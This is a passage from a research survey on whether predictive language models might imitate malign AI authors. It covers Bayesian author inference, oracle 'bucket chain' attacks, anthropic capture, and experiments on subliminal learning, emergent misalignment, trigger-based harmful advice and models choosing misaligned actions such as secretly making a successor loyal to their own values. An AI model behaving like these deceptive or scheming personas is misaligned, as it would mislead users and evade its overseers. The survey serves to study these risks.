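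*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) calls the general principle the prediction orthogonality hypothesis and credits it to the pseudonymous writer janus. According to this hypothesis, a model trained only to predict can simulate agents that pursue any objective with any degree of skill. In the paper's example, a model writing a story gives the hero enemies because stories usually contain them, even though they are bad for the hero, so the hero's goal is not the model's goal. Similarly, a model can complete a swindler's email without wanting anyone's money, and the email may still deceive the person who receives it.

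A consequence-blind model can still write manipulative text, because the author it predicts may have chosen every sentence for its effect on readers. Hubinger and colleagues write that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They worry most about a model predicting a malign AI far more capable than any person.

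### How a prompt points to an author

A base model doesn't know who wrote its prompt, so its prediction has to cover every possible author:

P(*next* | *prompt*) = Σ P(*author* | *prompt*) · P(*next* | *author*, *prompt*),

where the sum runs over the possible authors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an author given the prompt is proportional to two things multiplied together: how probable that author was beforehand, and how likely that author would be to produce the prompt.

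Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, two exceptional people had most likely played such a game. By 2022, computers had overtaken people at chess, so a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The same request would therefore lead a predictor to write the moves of a different kind of player.

Computers don't need to play many of the games for this to happen. Here is a case with invented numbers. Computers play 5% of the games in a database and reach the requested strength 90% of the time, while people reach it in one game out of 10,000. The probability that a game of this strength came from a computer is

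(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.0001),

or about 99.8%.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift to happen in writing. As AI systems produce more of the text on the internet, any given page is more likely to have an AI author. As these systems improve, the best pages also become more likely to be theirs. A user who asks for unusually good work therefore makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, even if the user doesn't intend this.

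### A worked example

A user who wants a full solution to the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) might write a prompt that only a document with such a solution, or a very convincing imitation, would match.

The numbers here are illustrative. Let *m* be the probability the model gives to a malign AI that could produce the requested text at will and would do so, and let *h* be the probability that people would produce it if there were no such AI. The malign share, meaning the probability that the malign AI is the author, is

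*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*h*).

The table uses *m* = 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one in 10,000.

| Probability that people would produce the text | Malign share |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 1% |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 9% |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 50% |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 91% |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 99% |

The model's estimate of *m* is the same in every row. The malign share rises only because the user asks for something people are less and less likely to write.

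If people are less likely to produce the requested text than a malign AI is to exist, the malign AI becomes the more likely author. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that we should expect such a prompt to return that AI's output. Prompts for text only slightly more probable than this are still hardly safe. To keep the chance of malign authorship below one in 1,000, the user would have to request something that people would produce with a probability of about 10%.

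Adding detail to the prompt doesn't remove the floor. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI could fake any observation a prompt describes. If the AI would match the prompt only one time in 100, the floor drops by a factor of 100, to 10<sup>−6</sup>.

Users may also misjudge whether a prompt falls below the floor, because that depends on the probability the model assigns to it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model has learned enough about international politics to assign an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. A prompt describing such a war could then fall below the floor, even if the user thinks the war is quite possible.

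Repeated use increases the risk. At a malign share of 1%, a user who draws 100 independent samples has a 63% chance of getting at least one from the malign AI. If the model were sure whether the author was malign and only the user were in doubt, the risk would not grow with more samples, because either all of them would come from the malign AI or none would.

### No malign AI has to exist

Hubinger and colleagues expect language models to predict the output of malign superintelligences before any such AI exists, and so without any examples of its writing in the training data. They argue that a model only needs to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and might try to do dangerous things, and people can already represent that possibility. Any good predictor should give it a probability above zero, and a higher one when the prompt calls for something people would struggle to write.

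The hypothetical AI would only have to publish alignment research that manipulates its readers, and a predictor would then show its users its best guess at that research. Not every malign AI would care about deceiving the model's users, but Hubinger and colleagues think the problem arises if some would. The AI also wouldn't need to have these particular users in mind, since a flawed solution written to fool researchers in the predicted world might fool researchers in this one too.

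Hubinger and colleagues also argue that the predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. They compare it to a human safety researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting this researcher's advice would be foolish, even though the researcher has only human abilities. They think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

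Asking about later dates increases the risk, because the future probably contains more powerful AI systems than the present. If the model gave a malign AI a probability of 10% by the date in the prompt, the minimum risk of getting such an AI's output would rise to 10% too. Asking for the same solution today doesn't avoid the problem, since its sudden appearance would be so surprising that a hidden AI might be the best explanation.

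Hubinger and colleagues conclude from these points that using predictors to get alignment research from the future would do nothing to lower the overall risk: "We're only safe if we were already going to be safe". If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist by then, the predicted research probably comes from people and is safe to read. If misaligned AIs are likely to exist, the research probably comes from them.

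That conclusion applies to prompts without further precautions, and in much of their paper they look for precautions that would change it. The conclusion also assumes that the model's expectations are about right. If they were too pessimistic, the model could write manipulative text even in a world that was never in danger. It could also give useful answers in a world that was in danger, if its expectations were too optimistic.

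### Messages to an oracle from a hostile AI

Participants in Armstrong's 2019 contest for oracle questions had already noticed a version of this problem. Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, over some future period. He thought this would be safe because the posts would resemble what the forum's members would have written. A commenter on *Contest* asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate the members. The reply was that they could use a private forum within a safety team if that was a realistic concern.

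In another entry, the operators promised that if the oracle's answer was erased, they would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, and the oracle had to predict that message. The entry also warned against extending the scheme by having each message pass on a later one. If a hostile AI arose in the world where the oracle stayed silent, it could take over the chain of messages. Each oracle would then accurately predict a message that the AI had shaped, and the AI's text could reach the present through decades of overlapping predictions. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020), Armstrong awarded $150 to a participant called cousin_it for finding this "bucket chain" flaw.

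The erasure still keeps the oracle from influencing the message it has to predict, but it doesn't stop other people and machines from doing so. A later comment credited Chris Leong with a similar point and suggested that the problem might also affect Christiano's counterfactual oversight and, more generally, predictors and imitators of people.

One participant pointed out that the attack is less likely because the hostile AI would live in a world where the answer had been erased, so its message could only help it in a different world, where people did read the answer. It would have to sacrifice something in its own world for the sake of one that, from its point of view, never happened. Some agents might reason this way, but not all would.

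### Data from a simulation

Hubinger and colleagues describe a related worry, which they call anthropic capture. A malign AI in the future might run many simulations of the model and its training data to influence what the model predicts. If the model gave a high probability to its data coming from such a simulation, it would have to predict whatever the AI running the simulation chose to show next. Improbable prompts would make a simulation seem more likely, because a lucky result from a random number generator is rare in nature but easy to arrange in a simulation. This puts another floor under the risk, and no prompt can lower it, since anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. The risk depends largely on what the model treats as its "camera", the process whose output it predicts. A model that predicts one particular physical process, such as web pages reaching a crawler,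 has no reason to predict the contents of a simulated web, but a model that considers every possible source of its data would include simulations. A model might never track this possibility, because doing so doesn't improve its performance in training, but a very general search for explanations would find it anyway.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to an older argument of this kind by Paul Christiano. In his version, intelligent beings elsewhere broadcast data that match a predictor's observations, then insert well-timed "mistakes" that serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor would prefer a simpler explanation, in which the data come straight from whatever process the beings use to choose their broadcasts, with no beings involved. The broadcasts would be a more plausible explanation if the beings imitated fewer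 worlds, but then they would be unlikely to pick this one. The reply is persuasive against distant beings who have to guess which world to imitate, but weaker against a future AI on Earth, which would have records of the model and its corpus.

### Do language models infer authors this way?

Language models pick up clues about who wrote a text, but evidence from Hubinger and colleagues suggests that the models of 2022 did so erratically. The researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI and then complete the sentence "This article was written by". The model wrote "an AI writer". When the sentence came before the essay, it wrote "Sophia". In the first case, the model may have detected that its own prose was machine-written. But that sentence may also be more common at the end of AI-written articles, and post-training may have made the model more likely to call itself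 an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also asked the same model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and found obvious gaps in its judgment. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which suggests that it took text from the future for fiction. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on the midterm elections dated to years without any, and one about snow in New York dated to July. A model that misses such errors is unlikely to weigh a one-in-10,000 chance of a hidden superintelligence carefully.

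More capable models may reason more carefully, and the argument gets stronger if they do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) defends its results on the dangers of relying on a Bayesian imitator in a similar way. Those results concern Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computable explanation of the data and that no real system can carry out. The paper accepts that this is unrealistic but describes the method as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. It argues that if something goes wrong even with such reasoning, developers should be wary as their own systems become more careful and open-minded.

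Careful reasoning would not ensure a sensible value for *m*, because pretraining barely tests it. If a Bayesian model gives a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> to a malign AI having shaped its corpus, when in fact none has, the mistake adds at most −ln(1 − 10<sup>−4</sup>), or about 0.0001, to its total loss over trillions of tokens. Ten times that probability would add at most about 0.001. Gradient descent can barely correct differences this small, so two models with practically the same loss could have floors that are orders of magnitude apart.

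### Jokes, novels and empty promises

The worked example has only two possible authors, but a reader of a document called "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" would probably suspect a third, such as someone writing a parody, science fiction or a paper that overstates its results. When Hubinger and colleagues prompted a later version of GPT-3.5 with this title, it wrote that "unfortunately, there is no single solution" and then described the problem in general terms. It seems to have predicted the kind of article that usually has such a title.

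Suppose people would genuinely solve the problem with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, but would write a joke, story or overconfident paper matching the prompt with probability 10<sup>−2</sup>. Adding these authors to the example lowers the malign share from 99% to about 1%, and nearly all the model's answers are then worthless but harmless.

The user still doesn't have a solution and will probably try to rule out the fakes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations such as news reports, detailed reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. If only one fake in 100,000 could match all of this, while a genuine solution or a malign AI's version always would, the malign share returns to 99%, because the extra evidence rules out careless and joking authors much more effectively than it rules out a skilled deceiver.

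Current models will most likely respond to an overambitious prompt with a disappointing answer. The danger begins when users can exclude disappointing answers and the model is good enough to produce better ones.

### Would the text manipulate anyone?

A model's guess at what a superintelligence would write may be no more persuasive than a novelist's. Cohen and Hutter make this point about a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In their summary, an AI trained to imitate people comes to treat its own recent actions as part of a story about a superintelligence, expects the superintelligence to take over the world, and therefore does so itself. They doubt that an AI trained on human actions would reach this conclusion. Even if it did, they argue, it would be imitating a human storyteller who doesn't know how to take over the world. The storyteller would describe the strategy in broad terms, and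 the description would not change the real world.

This is a strong objection to fears of immediate catastrophe, but a text can do harm without containing a workable plan for world conquest. In 2022, a Google engineer became convinced that a chatbot was sentient and asking for help. Bereska and Gavves cite the case as evidence that a simulated character can influence people outside the simulation. The chatbot was far weaker than today's models. One engineer's reaction is little evidence of how most readers would respond, but it shows that persuading somebody doesn't require superhuman skill.

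A bad safety proposal may not need to be persuasive in this sense. A competent human expert could write a plan for training AI systems that looks sound but contains a flaw few reviewers would notice. A human-level model predicting a deceptive author could write such a plan too, and its users would be reading it with the intention of carrying it out.

Imitation may not limit an AI to human-level skill either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because developers train the AI on almost all sources of written text rather than on one person's work. The system could plan with broader knowledge than any person has, and carry out its plans quickly with software tools and high-speed search.

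Tools also weaken another of Cohen and Hutter's arguments, which relies on the difference between working out a plan and carrying it out. If part of a predictor calculates which emails would get a rocket to the moon, no rocket takes off unless something sends the emails. But many current systems pass a model's output directly to programs that send messages or run code, so a plan that the model attributes to a malign author could take effect before anyone reads it.

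### How large is the prior?

With *m* at 10<sup>−12</sup> instead of 10<sup>−4</sup>, even a text that people would produce only one time in a million would have a malign share of one in a million. Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate *m*, but they think it could be quite high by the time anyone has built such a powerful predictor. Uncertainty about what other AI companies have privately developed might be enough to raise it.

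Cohen and Hutter are much more optimistic about systems trained to imitate people. They argue that an AI that took over the world and killed everyone would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done this. Their argument works best for a corpus written only by people. A language model trained on recent web pages learns to predict both human authors and many AI authors, and the fact that people have never done something is weaker evidence about what those AIs would do.

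An AI author is not necessarily malign, however. Most AI-written pages come from commercial assistants asked for product descriptions or articles. If an excellent text had a 90% chance of coming from an AI, and one such AI in 1,000 were malign, the chance that a malign AI wrote it would be about 0.1%. The chess example shows why a request for excellent work might lead a model to predict an AI author. Showing that this AI would be malign takes a further argument, which Hubinger and colleagues base on requests that no ordinary AI or person could satisfy.

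Less dramatic faults are much more probable. An assistant that learned to flatter its raters is a realistic author for a model to predict, and an accurate prediction would include the flattery. Recent training data may also make worse behavior more plausible to a model, since it can include reports such as METR's account of agents breaking into outside systems. Experiments are needed to measure how much such text changes a model.

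Estimating *m* for a particular model is difficult. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a model how probable various future events are before describing them in a prompt, though they expect this to be much harder for alternative versions of the present. Another problem with asking directly about hidden superintelligences is that the answer would reflect what people, or AIs, usually write after such a question, which may be quite different from the probability that affects the model's other predictions.

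## What do experiments show about AI-written and AI-related text in training data?

GPT-3.5 ended an essay it had written by naming "an AI writer" as the author. This is only weak evidence that language models predict AI authors, because it was a single essay and OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. Hubinger and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always chose its most probable token and should have produced the same text on every run. It did when they repeated the test that day, but the output was different when they tried again later, and they concluded that something about the model must have changed.

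Later experiments used far more text and, in some cases, base models. They bear on three claims. There is good evidence for the first two, that models learn what people write about badly behaved AIs and that training or prompting can get models to imitate those AIs. There is hardly any evidence for the third, that an ordinary request for excellent work is enough to get models to imitate them. The argument that a predictor might write what a malign AI would write needs all three.

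### Recognizing an AI author

Current assistants are very good at telling AI text from human text when asked. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time, without web access or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts that were entirely the work of AI. It wrongly labelled the prose as AI-written in one of 9,687 English documents by people. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For models from eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%.

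This ability is recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both prose and ideas correctly 27% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The best models now score 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a 0.94 correlation with general capability, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that better predictors will be better at working out who wrote a text.

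GPT-3.5 often took newspaper articles with late dates for fiction, but newer models depend much less on dates. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models each changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. Dates can still mislead a model that relies on them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the prose of about 80% of texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, but only 35% of those where it argued that a date showed the text was older than language models.

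All these models had been post-trained and were answering a direct question. A base model continuing a document is not asked one, and it could hold information about the author without using it in its prediction.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports, as earlier studies had, that some post-trained models can identify their own writing, but that base models cannot when asked directly. The main experiment tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, on about 30 one-sentence news summaries from each kind of author. The model assigned a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own summaries, and close to zero to having written those by people.

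However, it was just as confident about summaries written by its own base model. It also labeled summaries as its own when it had written them while playing a librarian (89%), but not while playing a pirate (5%). It seems to recognize the usual assistant style more than its own work. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a related difference inside post-trained models, which represent uncertainty about the next token in largely separate ways when reading their own output and when reading other text.

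Not every post-trained model is good at recognizing its own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written a text and which of the ten had written it. Its subtitle refers to the "incapability" of AI self-recognition.

Asking a base model whether it wrote something may be the wrong test, because the model treats the question as more text to continue. A post on the forum LessWrong, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, instead tested nine base models with a plain dialogue in which a user asks an assistant who it is. OLMo-3-32B, an open base model, identified the assistant as GPT in 25.6% of its answers and as Claude in 4.0%. Its training corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, so a model trained to predict that corpus could well predict that an assistant is ChatGPT.

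The model was then fine-tuned on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after any that named a model or a company were removed. When people had written the answers, it called itself GPT 45.5% of the time and Claude 2.8% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's answers instead raised the GPT figure to 70.5%, and training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the Claude figure to 52.8%.

Style appears to be the main cue. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost vanished in two of the three models tested and fell by more than half in the third. The effect was also stronger in base models with more recent training data, which contains more AI text. Pythia, an older base model, showed no clear effect.

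These results are the best evidence so far that pretraining teaches a model to connect a writing style with a particular AI author. The study was small, with one training run per set-up and 22 questions. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo-3-32B.

The new identity also seems shallow. After training on Claude's answers, a post-trained Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. But its answers to 20 sensitive questions about China were far closer to the Chinese government's positions than Claude's were. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it described the island as an inalienable part of China, while Claude called the island's status contested.

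Models also misidentify themselves outside experiments. In a quick survey of 102 models, *some models don't identify with their official name* found that 36 identified themselves as a different language model at least once. DeepSeek V3 wrote in its reasoning, "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly." Text by ChatGPT in the training data could explain this, but the survey didn't test for causes.

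### Traits in unrelated text

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a small Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model.

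The teacher and student have to share an origin, meaning that both start from the same underlying model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose fine-tuning gives the teacher its trait by changing the shared parameters by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference between them, it moves the student's parameters in the direction *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*. How far this carries the student along *d* depends on

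*d*<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input at all, including number sequences, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change or leaves it where it was along that direction. A student with a different origin has different parameters, in which the change *d* may have nothing to do with cats. The calculation covers a teacher that got its trait from a prompt only if some small change in its parameters would have had the same effect.

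Subliminal learning is an unlikely way for traits to spread through the web, because a new model trained from scratch on web pages doesn't share an origin with the models that wrote them. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If this is right, the experiments are even weaker evidence about pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters. The GPT results are hard to use as a test of this explanation because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

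The identity experiments on LessWrong also used LoRA, but training on Claude's answers changed even models unrelated to Claude, including OLMo and Qwen, so a shared origin can't explain the effect. The experimenters think the base models had already learned from their pretraining data how Claude writes and what it calls itself.

### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether stories and articles about AI affect a model's behavior. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They filtered out most of this text for some models and, for others, added synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes decision and behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the corpus and took many forms, including news articles,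 research papers and science fiction.

They then told each base model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the scenarios based on articles but not those in the scenarios based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

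| Change to the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% |

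A model that guessed would score 50%, so the much-quoted rise from 45% to 51% only goes from slightly better than guessing to about the level of guessing. The rise also didn't carry over to the textbook questions. The models trained on text about misaligned AIs in a final billion tokens provide stronger evidence, because they chose the misaligned action well over half the time, even in situations that no synthetic document had described.

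Filtering lowered the misaligned share, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes small models somewhat more misaligned. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed general discussion of AI as well as descriptions of hostile machines, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of that text was responsible.

The effects were more complicated after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave their main models the same instruction tuning and preference alignment. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about aligned AIs throughout training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model. The model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout training also chose the misaligned action less often than the unmodified model, 27% of the time compared with 35%, when the prompt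 contained only instructions on how to answer. One possible explanation is that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. When the researchers added documents about misaligned AIs only in roughly the last tenth of training, the model still chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after post-training.

Two sets of fictional stories about admirable AIs helped much less than the documents that addressed the test situations directly. On a personality test, a model trained on filtered data plus documents about misaligned AIs scored lowest for traits such as manipulativeness. The good documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general.

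Even the large effects warrant caution. Each version of the model had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a deception. The models are far smaller than those that companies deploy, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that is now common. The training data also contained nearly 3,000 synthetic documents of each kind for every article question, a much higher concentration than any natural corpus would have.

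The experiment supports the claim that models learn how AIs supposedly behave, and that they behave this way when someone tells them they are AIs. It doesn't show that they would behave this way without being told.

### From bad advice to a bad character

Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of training can change a model's apparent character. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

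Researchers have since reproduced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. It then shifted the model's activations in a direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. This lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, so the fine-tuned model still had a usable representation of honesty.

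In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain these results by arguing that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each post-training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the response in that example. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants.

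This is the same kind of inference as guessing the author of a prompt. To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a probability of one in 10,000 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer would insert a security hole 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 1% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 90, so the probability is about 45% after two examples and nearly 99% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would write it equally often, and the examples would not change the odds of malice.

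Experiments have tested this last prediction. When researchers add a request for insecure code to the same training examples, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Gradient descent doesn't literally calculate these odds, but the result is hard to explain by the insecure code alone, since the code is the same in both cases.

Studies of models' internal activity also support the account. Marks and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who identified a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that became stronger after such fine-tuning. Strengthening the pattern increased the misaligned behavior, and weakening it reduced the behavior. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the fine-tuning had apparently drawn on something the model had already learned.

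Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions produced much more misaligned answers than others. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions these would be, even when the activations came from the model before its post-training. This fits the idea that the characters existed before the fine-tuning, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that misalignment spreads most to questions the model represents similarly to the training examples.

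Descriptions in training data can change a model's behavior without any demonstrations. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues report, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin's replies.

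In another of their examples, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal. The model had learned a description of a bad AI and could imitate it. But the researchers had already written that it had a secret goal, and the rest of its answer to the user was harmless.

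The persona account is easier to support than to refute. When an assistant contradicts itself over simple arithmetic, which few human characters would do, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a character and failing. That may be true, but most counterexamples could be explained the same way. Marks and colleagues also warn that current methods may be better at finding representations a model reuses from pretraining than ones it learned later, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is. They are unsure whether the Assistant explains all of a system's behavior or whether the underlying model could have goals of its own.

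*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned an assistant to write stories about everyday situations, in some of which a human character committed sabotage. In later conversations, the assistant often gave harmful advice when a trigger was present, even if only 1.7% of the stories had involved sabotage. In one test, the trigger was a user insulting it. This result is harder for the account to explain. A decent assistant might write a story about a saboteur, so by the account's own reasoning these stories should reveal little about the Assistant's character. Traits may pass from characters to their narrator more crudely than the inference about malicious programmers suggests.

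The training corpus may also leave an AI assistant's character unclear. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that most examples of chatbots in pretraining data are well behaved, while experts who write about such systems emphasize their failures. A model entering post-training could therefore play the assistant as sincerely helpful, or as deceptive while appearing helpful. Both characters would give the same answers during training, so training could not correct the deceptive one, and ordinary tests of behavior would miss it. The paper gives no experimental evidence for this argument.

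### Requests for excellent work

None of these experiments tested whether a request for unusually good work makes a model imitate a malign AI. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AIs and offered them a misaligned option. Emergent misalignment required fine-tuning on harmful examples, and someone else wrote the opening words of the paperclip answer, which were about a secret goal. Desai and colleagues found that models can recognize an AI author, but they didn't test whether asking for better writing changed the predicted author.

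The identity experiments give an indirect reason to doubt that it would happen with current models. After training on a recent assistant's answers, models mostly named an older and more popular assistant from the same company. GPT-5.5's answers had much less effect on OLMo-3-32B than GPT-4o's did, probably because GPT-5.5's are less like the ChatGPT text in OLMo's corpus. When these models infer an AI author, they seem to default to familiar chatbots, which are mostly harmless.

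Asking a model for something no existing chatbot could write might have a different effect, because the model would have no real examples to imitate. It could draw on discussions of future superintelligent AIs, but *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that these focus heavily on misalignment.

Researchers could investigate this by giving a base model prompts for increasingly difficult work, such as mathematical proofs or security reviews. At each level of difficulty, they would measure the probability the model assigns to the author being an AI and check the work for flaws that look deliberate. They would need to compare these flaws with ordinary mistakes, which also become more common as tasks get harder. Repeating the test on the models that Tice and colleagues released, which differ mainly in the descriptions of AI in their training data, would show whether those descriptions make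 a difference. A negative result would be reassuring about models of that size, but with 6.9 billion parameters, they are probably too weak to produce the kind of work that is supposed to cause the problem.

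## How could a predictor be conditioned to predict people and not AIs?

A user who asks a predictor for expert work wants the most likely author of that work to be a person. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose asking only for things that people could write, and choosing prompts and training data that make AI authors unlikely. They consider about a dozen ways to do this and find a weakness in each.

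### What a prompt can establish

A prompt tells the model what its "camera" has recorded, not what is true. Suppose a user wants to rule out a hidden AI and types "No powerful AI exists." People in a world without such an AI might write that sentence, but so might people who had failed to notice one, or the AI itself. Bayes' rule shows how far the sentence should change the model's estimate:

P(*AI* | *text*) / P(*no AI* | *text*) = [P(*AI*) / P(*no AI*)] · [P(*text* | *AI*) / P(*text* | *no AI*)].

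If the sentence is equally probable in both worlds, the last factor is one and the odds of a hidden AI stay the same. To lower those odds, a prompt has to contain text that is less likely to appear in a world with such an AI, but a capable enough AI could fake almost any text.

Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of prompt an observation conditional. The model can still infer facts that the prompt doesn't state. For example, a user could show the model that a researcher has started a project and ask for the results a year later, which requires the model to estimate what the researcher did in between. The model can also infer earlier facts from later events. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is probably there today.

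A small change to a prompt can change the kind of document a model predicts. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction claiming that the report contained a full solution. The researchers couldn't tell whether this text was the model's best attempt at a solution or a prediction of a report that only claims to have one. The same change didn't seem to work on the base model.

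A model might also recognize a very improbable text as a prompt, since the web contains many examples of prompts, and predict the rest of the prompt instead of an answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can prevent this by making prompts more realistic, because some things are easier to check than to fake. For example, anyone can verify the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding them may be practically impossible. They hope instead that models will learn to treat a prompt as if it had appeared in the corpus. AI companies have a commercial reason to solve this problem, since a model that only extends its prompts is of little use.

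### True dates and sources

If a user asks for an article from 2040, a model may predict what somebody today would write under that date. Developers could discourage this by tagging every training document with its true date and web address, between special markers. For example, a post might be tagged with alignmentforum.org and a date in 2022. After training, the user would write the same address with a date in 2040 and let the model continue.

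The tags would appear at random points in the documents, so the model would also learn to predict a tag from the text before it. Users could then check a prompt by adding the opening marker after it and seeing which date and source the model predicts as most likely. Developers could in principle add a field that records whether a person or an AI wrote the document, but they would have to know this for the training data.

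A good predictor will allow for the possibility that a tag is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers commit to using only genuine tags in training, and make this commitment as obvious to the model as they can. A false tag in a user's prompt would then do no harm, provided the model has learned to predict only its training data and not every text that looks similar. Tags with future dates need particular care because they are always wrong at the time of training, and even a few could teach the model that documents with such dates are mislabeled.

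Developers could also train the model on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. Predicting next month's news would then resemble its training. However, most consecutive training documents would be close together in time, and a model that has learned to predict a day ahead may not be able to predict 20 years ahead.

Even perfect tags don't ensure that a predictor predicts people rather than AIs. They make it more likely that a post comes from a certain website in 2040, but an AI may well have written that website's posts by then. Hubinger and colleagues are undecided about whether users should ask the predictor about the future or about an alternative version of the present.

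### Worlds with fewer or safer AIs

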